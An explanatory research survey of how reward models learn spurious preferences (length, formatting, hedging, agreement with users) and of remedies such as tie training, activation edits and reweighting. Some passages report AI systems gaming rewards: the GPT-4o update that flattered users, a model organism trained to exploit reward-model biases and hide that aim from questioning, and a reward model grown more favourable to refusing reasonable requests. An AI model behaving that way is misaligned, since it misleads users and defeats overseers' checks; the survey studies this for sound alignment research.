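Σw = (2/β)μ

Two properties of the data can lead a reward model to put weight on a spurious feature. One is mean spurious bias, where winners have more of the feature on average. The other, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, is a correlation between how winners and losers differ in causal features and how they differ in spurious ones. They prove that if either property is present, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning it is zero only if the terms happen to cancel exactly.

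The worked example contains both a typical case and an exception. Let c be 1 if the model can see that the winner is better and 0 if it cannot, and let s be +1 if the winner is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The averages are 0.5 for c, 0.2 for s, 0.5 for c², 1 for s² and 0.1 for the product cs. With β = 1, the equations are:

0.5 w_c + 0.1 w_s = 1.0

0.1 w_c + 1.0 w_s = 0.4

The solution gives length a weight of 0.20, which is lower than the exact 0.41 because the approximation penalises scores that overshoot in pairs where correctness already determines the verdict. If the model could detect the substance in every pair, the equations would become w_c + 0.2 w_s = 2 and 0.2 w_c + w_s = 0.4. Length would then get a weight of exactly zero, even though the longer answer would still win 60% of the time.

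A commenter under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, writes that ordinary training will put weight on how good a response looks "even if your preference data perfectly matches the actual goodness of responses". That is true in the half-visible case but not in the fully visible one. More generally, if labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the underlying score is a weighted sum of causal features visible to the model, the exact loss is lowest with no weight on anything else. The weight on length in the worked example comes from information the model cannot see.

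Weight on a spurious feature does no harm while the correlation holds. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part due to limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to the change in the correlation, which doesn't. They trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it on pairs in which the correlation was reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

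Optimising a policy can change the correlation even when the users and their questions stay the same. Suppose the policy in the worked example pads its weaker answers until the longer answer is better in only 40% of the unseen pairs. The reward model's accuracy then falls from 80% to 70%, below the 75% it would get by ignoring length.

Zhang and colleagues found that DPO training increased policies' use of bold text and lists, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The increase was faster with repeated rounds of training, in which the policy generated new answers for the reward model to compare. One round on 20,000 pairs had about as much effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000.

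### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and choosing the winner of each pair at random. They call this tie training. It needs no change to the loss, because the ties enter the dataset as ordinary comparisons.

Random labels on tied pairs penalise any confident preference between the two answers. Suppose a reward model scores the longer answer in a tied pair 0.41 higher. The loss is 0.51 when the label favours that answer and 0.92 when it favours the other. The average is 0.71, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores the two equally. Training on ties therefore pushes the difference in scores towards zero. It does not reduce the weight on correctness, since the two answers are equally correct.

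In the worked example, adding one tie for every unseen pair lowers the longer answer's win rate in these comparisons from 60% to 55%. The weight on length falls from 0.41 to 0.20, and the effect on the policy at β = 0.1 falls from a factor of 58 to about 7. More ties would reduce the weight further but never make it negative, whereas adding pairs in which the shorter answer always wins could bias the model against length.

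Moya and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with an artificial task of choosing between two hotels. Price, distance and rating helped determine which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training data.

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
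|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Ordinary pairs and ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties in this experiment differed strongly in the irrelevant details. With ties that differed less, accuracy under the reversed correlation was only 77%, so the gain did not come just from having more data.

A developer can use tied pairs to weaken a correlation without knowing what the correlation is. If the pairs differ in many ways, training reduces the weight on all of those differences, including ones that nobody has identified. This is the reply to a commenter on the post who objected that changing the dataset to weaken a correlation "seems somewhat like cheating". Annotators can supply tied pairs by saying that two answers are equally good. According to the post, some companies seem to collect these judgements already and then discard them.

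But someone still has to establish that two answers are equally good. Another commenter imagined a quick judgement that correlates 0.8 with true quality and a careful one that correlates 0.95, with similar errors in both. Using pairs that the careful judgement rates as ties would reduce reliance on what merely looks good at a glance. These ties could not correct the errors that the careful judgement also makes, as the person who replied to the comment agreed.

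This suggests that when verdicts are expensive, an expert's finding of "no difference" is worth keeping. But that finding takes as much work as any other verdict. If a hurried expert misses an error and calls two answers equal, random labels will teach the reward model to ignore that error. Developers could make ties with less work by rewriting an answer's style, but the rewriting may also change the substance, as Reber and colleagues found.

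### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties have much more effect than others. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each tie would change the model's reliance on spurious features. The effect depends on how strongly the model already prefers one of the tied responses and whether correcting that preference moves the weights in a useful direction. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, and some ties increase that reliance.

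The full calculation takes a lot of compute and requires a measure of the spurious features. A simpler rule is to choose the ties with the largest score difference, which requires only running the model on each pair. The paper proves that this rule is the best, on average, among those that use only the scores, if the spurious differences follow a particular normal distribution and the added ties have a small total weight.

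The simple rule worked well on two tasks with the same small Llama model. One was a version of the hotel task. In the other, the safer of two responses was always the right choice, but it usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With the correlation reversed, training with 500 randomly chosen ties gave an accuracy of 74.6% on the hotel task, while 500 ties picked by the rule gave 92.1%. On the emoji task, using the rule instead of random choice raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones.

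If an expert had to confirm each tie at $60, those 300 would cost $18,000 and the 750 would cost $45,000. The experiments didn't need an expert because a known edit produced the ties. With natural answers, the rule carries an extra risk. A large score difference may mean that the model relies on style, or that it has detected a real difference in quality that the annotator missed. Selecting for large differences would collect both kinds of pair, and training on the second kind would remove a correct preference. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

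### Preferences that come from the base model

A reward model can also have preferences that no label taught it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. In an earlier study, a Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

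To measure this more broadly, they used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as success and skill, and with communion, such as friends and family. Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The original language models already showed the same tendencies in the probabilities they gave these words, before they were turned into reward models.

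Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, with the same data and settings for both. The gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking. More data helped, and with about 100,000 comparisons the gap largely disappeared. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. A large gap remained between two reward models from another group after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model.

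One-word answers are very different from expert reviews, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. These preferences also aren't surface correlates, because they need not predict any verdict in the training data. But they show that the base model influences the score where the labels don't determine it. The smallest dataset in these experiments had 13,000 comparisons, so a reward model trained on 5,000 expert verdicts might keep even more of its base model's preferences, however carefully the experts judged.

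## Biases documented in reward models

All the reward models in this section learned from ordinary preference data (quick human choices, website votes or AI-generated labels), and none from expert reviews or debates. The measurements therefore show which biases reward models tend to pick up, but not how strong those biases would be in a model trained on expensive verdicts.

### Length

Language models wrote longer answers after RLHF, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, traced this mainly to the reward models. Earlier researchers had noticed the growth but mostly attributed it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then used each one to train a language model. Human annotators labelled the first dataset, and the labels in the second came from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer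 site. In the third, a language model wrote one reply meant to be helpful and another meant to be unhelpful, and the label recorded which was which.

| Dataset and labels | Longer response wins | Correlation of length and score | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions, human choices | 55.7% | 0.72 | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions, upvotes | 59.6% | 0.55 | 58% | 59% |
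| Dialogue, AI-generated labels | 63.1% | 0.67 | 63% | 64% |

The correlations are across eight responses to the same prompt, so differences between prompts did not cause them. The reward model trained on the dataset whose labels favoured length least had the highest correlation. It was also the least accurate, at 61.5% on held-out pairs against 70% and 80% for the other two. This fits the argument that a reward model relies on length where it cannot detect substance, although three datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

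Reinforcement learning made the answers longer, increasing the average from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared each group's average reward before and after training. For general questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, so almost all of the gain came from moving to longer answers. Gains within groups made up 27% of the total for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

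The last column of the table comes from an experiment without a learned reward model. Singhal and colleagues used this formula as the reward:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The formula scores an answer only by its length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5. On all three datasets, training with the formula worked about as well as training with the learned reward, measured by how often simulated annotators preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

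These annotators were language models and may have favoured long answers, but length alone doesn't explain their choices. Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the original model to each general question. Those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained with the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The training also penalised drift from the original model, which may have led the model to fill the extra space with description rather than repetition.

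One study tracked how confidently each reward model predicted the labels during training. On most pairs, the models gave the two answers similar scores. Their confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. A fairly small number of pairs whose labels were easy to predict from length may therefore have had a large effect on what the models learned.

By 2026, the bias had reversed in several leading models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on grade-school mathematics. They had a small language model attempt each question 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct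 solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. Its 83.7% score comes almost entirely from favoring longer solutions. On a test where correct solutions happened to be longer, it would look about as good as the best of the newer models.

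The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 percentage points when the correct solution was made longer. A careful evaluator might prefer a concise correct solution to a verbose one, but should still rank both above a wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. That is plausible, but the old and new models also differ in many other ways. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes into some of the longer solutions, which would justify part of the drop.

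On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the same four models' scores correlate positively with answer length, at between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, so they don't contradict the mathematics result. But a developer who saw only the pooled figures might lower the scores of longer answers to compensate, which would worsen the errors on verbose correct solutions.

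### Formatting, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten pairs to compare people with four reward models of between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference datasets. Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, only about 11 points below the roughly 50% expected from random scores. This figure does not measure their general accuracy, because the rewriting had removed most of the other differences that would normally help a model choose.

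Disagreement varied widely between features. Models and people disagreed least about lists, at 12.6%. Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. For general chat, the reward models share this preference with their users, but it would be a bias in a model meant to predict verdicts on correctness alone.

For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than random scoring. The vagueness result is more serious because those prompts were mostly research questions about language processing, for which a reader needs specific claims. In one case, a reward model preferred an answer with many broad statements to a detailed one.

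Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured the correlation between how much two answers differed in a feature and which answer was chosen. Averaged over the features, it was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. The reward models clearly tended to choose the answer with more of a feature, while people slightly tended to choose the one with less. Squaring the correlations suggests that the features account for roughly 13% of the variation in the models' choices and 1% of the variation in people's.

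To look for the source of the difference, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Jargon was therefore associated with being chosen in ordinary answers, but people disliked it more when rewriting isolated it from other features. This fits the explanation that jargon accompanied expert content in the training data and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people may instead notice a feature more when little else differs between two answers.

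Neither explanation accounts for how a 54.4% imbalance became such a strong preference. The preference may have come partly from the language models underlying the reward models, which can have biases of their own. The samples are also small, at 100 pairs per feature, so the rate for a single reward model has a standard error of about five percentage points.

A test on answers that nobody had rewritten found a similar bias. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, to build a set of pairs in which style conflicts with the users' choice. Five reward models agreed with the users on 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs, and four of the five did worse than chance. This suggests that when the two conflict, style usually outweighs the users' preference. The figures don't measure how often style misleads a reward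 model in practice, because any model that prefers style will do badly on pairs selected this way.

### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects the scores that answers receive. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench and, without changing the answers themselves, added a line to each giving a random confidence score out of 10, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low. They tested a reward model called ArmoRM and a language model trained with DPO, which can also score answers.

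When two answers differed only in the number, both models consistently favoured the answer with the higher number. They did this with the better answer from each original pair and also with the worse one, where a low number would have been more appropriate. When Leng and colleagues gave the worse answer a high number and the better answer a low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without numbers.

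Unlike response length, explicit confidence scores are rare in preference datasets, so they can hardly have predicted the labels in training. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to high confidence scores, or treated the score as a grade. In either case, searching the training data for confidence scores would not have revealed this bias.

Leng and colleagues also report that language models state higher confidence after RLHF. It is less clear how much this harms their calibration, which is usually measured by calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a Llama model that answered directly had an error of 0.46 before RLHF and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF. The error was 0.55 when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which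 let the biased reward model act on those scores directly. Across six datasets and two ways of answering, the error was higher with the confidence prompts than without them in nine of twelve comparisons. Some of the increase may have come from repeating the same instruction so often, which Leng and colleagues found lowered the quality of the model's answers in general.

Fein and colleagues tested hedged wording instead of numbers. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four possibilities in this order:

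plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged incorrect ≥ plain incorrect

The reward models often got the middle of this order wrong. When the correct answer included the hedge and the incorrect one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain incorrect one in only 26.5% of cases on multiple-choice mathematics. A policy trained against that score would usually receive a higher reward for a confident mistake than for a hedged correct answer.

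The four newer models also misranked incorrect answers on the same mathematics test, preferring a hedged incorrect answer to a plain one in only 0.7% to 5.6% of pairs. The one clear exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it preferred the hedged version of incorrect answers in 62.6% of pairs. The penalty for hedging therefore depends on the kind of question as well as on the model.

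On the mathematics test, the newer reward models penalised doubt even on questions they found difficult. They preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one in at least 99% of cases, whether or not they could pick out the correct answer when neither answer was hedged. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues added low, medium or high confidence labels and checked which one each reward model scored highest. The correlation between that choice and whether the model had identified the correct answer was at most 0.35, and almost zero for DeBERTa.

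These results matter for expert review, where honesty often requires saying that the evidence is uncertain. But the hedging experiment used only one phrase, in one-sentence answers. Explaining why a dose is uncertain gives the reader information that a stock phrase does not, and a reward model might score such an answer differently.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of sycophancy in the helpfulness part of a preference dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful, assertive or in line with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotators' choices from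 these labels.

The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

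*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows this explanation. It examined three preference datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A reward model could therefore learn from correct labels that agreement goes with good answers, then reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

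Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, which was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against corrections with and without an explanation. The reward model scored the agreeing response above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

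The 95% figure does not isolate the effect of agreement. The bare correction gave no details, so the two responses also differed in length and explanation. Sharma and colleagues had also used a related reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 samples. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but its agreeing responses were picked the same way. It estimates how well a reward model resists very persuasive falsehoods, which are rarer in ordinary use but which strong optimisation would select for.

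Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the best of up to 32 responses made a language model less likely to give answers biased by the user's opinion or to repeat the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise arguments that the user liked. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the text that the reward model scored, it consistently selected less sycophantic responses. The reward model could evidently detect some falsehoods that its ordinary scores did not penalise enough.

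Fein and colleagues tested whether newer models still have the bias. They added a sentence such as "I think the answer is 12" to the user's question, using only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the added sentence. The table shows how often the reward model then scored the user's suggestion highest.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
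|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. DeBERTa switched away from a correct answer about 40% of the time even when the user suggested that answer, so the added sentence seems to disrupt its scoring in general. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always kept the correct answer when the user suggested it, but switched to a wrong suggestion in more than half of cases, so it clearly favors agreement with the user.

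That model followed wrong suggestions on 75.6% of the mathematics questions but on only 26.5% of PlausibleQA. The mathematics answers were single sentences without any working, so the reward model would have had to solve the problem itself to reject the user's suggestion. The bias may therefore be strongest where an answer contains little evidence that it is correct, although Fein and colleagues didn't test this.

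On sycophancy, live AI judges differ from people more than reward models do. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People preferred the more flattering answer in about half of the pairs, while three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred it in roughly 75% to 85%. The four reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did, but still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. A reward model trained on these judges' verdicts would probably learn to prefer flattery more than people do.

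### Answer position and the style of particular models

Fein and colleagues also found that scores depend on where the correct option appears in a question. This is different from favouring the first of two responses, because reward models usually score one response at a time. They moved the correct option between positions A, B, C and D and measured how accurately each reward model picked it out. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 to 17.2 percentage points for the newer models, depending on the model and the subject, and reached 27.7 for DeBERTa.

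The effect also appeared when the options formed part of a sentence. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy on mathematics differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the question listed the correct option first or last. On BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks, the difference was zero. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. A policy cannot reorder the options in a user's question, but a reward with this bias could teach it to choose whichever the user mentions first.

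The final test examined whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. The researchers calculated how predictable each of 4,800 responses to real users' prompts was to ten language models. A response counts as typical of one model's style if it is more predictable to that model than to the other nine. For each reward model, the correlation between this measure and the score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For some individual language models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4, either positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores.

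A preference for text that resembles one language model's output is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because the test did not control for response quality. If that model writes better answers than the rest, a good reward model should favour text that resembles them.

If a small set of expensive verdicts covers answers from only two language models, and one is right more often, a reward model could still predict many verdicts by recognising which model wrote the answer. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may be more sensitive to style in fields that depend on expert feedback, such as mental health, but they did not measure this in those fields.

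### Effects on trained models

OpenAI has published explanations of two cases in which rewards had unintended effects on deployed models. Both rely on the company's internal data, and neither comes from a controlled experiment.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

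The ratings were one of several changes, including others to the model's memory of past conversations and the use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The account therefore doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem. It also doesn't show that a reward model had misread the ratings, since users may really give more approval to agreeable answers.

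OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response.

The second case was much more harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

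The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference. To examine the reward itself, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets. These words had presumably appeared alongside the playful writing that the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from a model trained on preferences or from a live judge, so the case shows how a surface correlate affects a policy but not how a reward model learns one.

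The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. As mentions of goblins increased in answers written with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI then found many examples containing the words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which suggests that answers from earlier models had carried the habit into later training. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone identified the cause.

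A policy can develop such habits without any information about its reward model. Researchers at Anthropic have examined a different case, in which a model learns about the biases of reward models and deliberately exploits them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of an earlier Anthropic test model with this behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, including preferences for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places and film recommendations at the end of an answer.

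Next, they generated several answers to each prompt and had a classifier count how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited. Training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers taught the model to exploit more of the biases. The researchers had held five biases out of this stage by removing every example in which any of the five was relevant. The model still exploited those five more often after this training. It had read about them in the documents, and training on the other biases was enough to make it act on what it had read.

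A final round of training taught the model to hide its aim. After that, automated questioning almost never elicited any mention of the biases, even when the questioner knew what to look for. However, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature inside the network that was active when the model exploited a bias, so examining a model's internal activity may reveal biases that questioning misses.

This experiment provides no evidence about the faults of any real reward model, because its biases were fictional and a classifier supplied the reward. The researchers also deliberately gave the model information about the biases. But papers such as the ones above describe real biases, and future language models may well be trained on those papers. Correcting one bias in the reward model would then remove the benefit of exploiting it, but the policy might still have learned about others.

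## Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can reduce it by editing the model, reweighting the training pairs, or adding new ones. But a policy is optimized against the whole reward, so removing the bonus for one feature can also change other features of the policy's outputs. The evidence for this again comes from ordinary preference data.

### Removing a direction from the activations

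Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in these activations that corresponds to length. They ran each reward model on verbose and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problems, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to unit length, is the direction p. For any new response with activations h, they removed the part of h that lies along p:

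corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the response lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. In most of the experiments α was 1, which removes all of it.

Suppose a reward model has only two activations, and its score is the first plus half the second. Longer answers have a higher second activation. A padded answer with activations (2.0, 3.0) scores 3.5, and a better, shorter one with (2.2, 1.0) scores 2.7. Removing the second activation changes the scores to 2.0 and 2.2, so the better answer scores higher. But if correct answers also tended to have a higher second activation, removing it would also remove part of the reward for correctness.

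The edit needs no retraining. On the mathematics test, it narrowed the score gap between verbose and concise correct solutions, both for DeBERTa, which favoured length, and for newer models that penalised it. On RewardBench 2, it reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. With a direction fitted to hedged answers, the edit also made all five reward models penalise hedging less.

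The edits had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits, 69.3% after removing the length direction and 70.1% after removing the hedging direction. Fein and colleagues also ran a formal test that allowed a loss of up to five points, but that margin is about as large as the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the measured drop of 0.8 points is better evidence that the loss was small.

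The right strength depends on the model. The table shows how removing the directions for low, medium and high confidence changed the correlation between a model's preferred confidence label and its correctness. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
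| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for one model and cut it by more than half for the other two. In those two models, the same directions evidently encoded both the bias and useful information about correctness. Agreement with the user was even harder to correct. No edit of this kind reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

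### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues left the preference data in place and changed how much each pair counts in training. Their method, called patterning, begins with an ordinary reward model and samples many slight variations of its weights that still fit the data well. Some variations do better than others on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the richer style. If the variations that fit a certain training pair well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the Hard score. The method estimates this for every pair and every part of the benchmark:

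effect = −covariance(loss on the benchmark part, loss on the pair − average training loss)

A negative effect means that more weight on the pair should lower the loss on that part of the benchmark. The researchers solved for the smallest change in weights that would raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. They aimed for a worse Easy score because relying on style inflates a model's score there. They then retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with the new weights.

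| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target per difficulty level | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, separate targets for each kind of task | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With one target per difficulty level, the gap between Easy and Hard on RM-Bench shrank from 45 points to 17, but the average hardly changed. The model relied less on style without getting better at recognising correct answers. Separate targets for each kind of task raised the average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the targets came from RM-Bench and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

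SteerRM, which suppresses a reward model's internal features for Markdown formatting, produces a similar trade-off without retraining. According to figures that Wang and colleagues quote, it raised Hard accuracy by 10.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.5 points on a different reward model. On another model, the Hard gain reached 13.2 points when SteerRM's developers used RM-Bench itself to choose the features.

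Results for separate tasks show a problem that is not visible in the averages. After the simpler reweighting, chat accuracy was 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, as expected of a model that ignores style. But on safety questions that a model should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The wrong response to these questions is a refusal, which is usually short. Wang and colleagues traced the fall to a small class of training pairs in which a full reply was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of those pairs, so although the reward model relied less on length, it became more favourable to refusing reasonable requests.

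Reweighting deletes no verdicts, which might appeal to a developer who paid a lot for them, but it can reverse some. The method gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, and the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs. At the same rate, the developer in the earlier example would reverse 265 of the 5,000 expert verdicts, which cost $15,900, without any sign that the experts had been wrong.

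### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues added rewritten pairs to the training data in which the answer with more of an unwanted feature loses. This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement with people remained. Unlike ties with random labels, these pairs always favor the answer with less of the feature, so too many could create the opposite bias.

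Tests of debiasing methods can easily miss a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe a related method by Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), which also added counterfactual pairs and raised a policy's length-adjusted win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. But the test of length bias in the reward model itself used only pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, so a reward model that had begun to penalize long answers would have passed.

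### How removing one bonus can increase another feature

Lamparth and colleagues call the wider problem reward bias substitution. A correction reduces reliance on one surface correlate, but optimisation shifts the policy towards another and the answers get no better. This can happen even when the correction works as intended, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a policy's answers differ only in length and tone, and most of its long answers hedge while most of its short ones sound confident. The reward model adds only 0.11 points for length, but at β = 0.1 that is enough to triple the probability of a long answer relative to a short one. It also adds 0.07 points for confidence, which doubles the probability of a confident answer relative to a hedged one.

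| Answer | Before training | Trained with both bonuses | Trained without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40.0% | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Long and confident | 10.0% | 22.2% | 13.3% |
| Short and hedged | 10.0% | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| Short and confident | 40.0% | 29.6% | 53.3% |
| All confident answers | 50.0% | 51.9% | 66.7% |

The confidence bonus is the same in the last two columns. The length bonus had been offsetting it by favouring long answers, most of which hedge. Removing the length bonus raised the share of confident answers from 52% to 67%.

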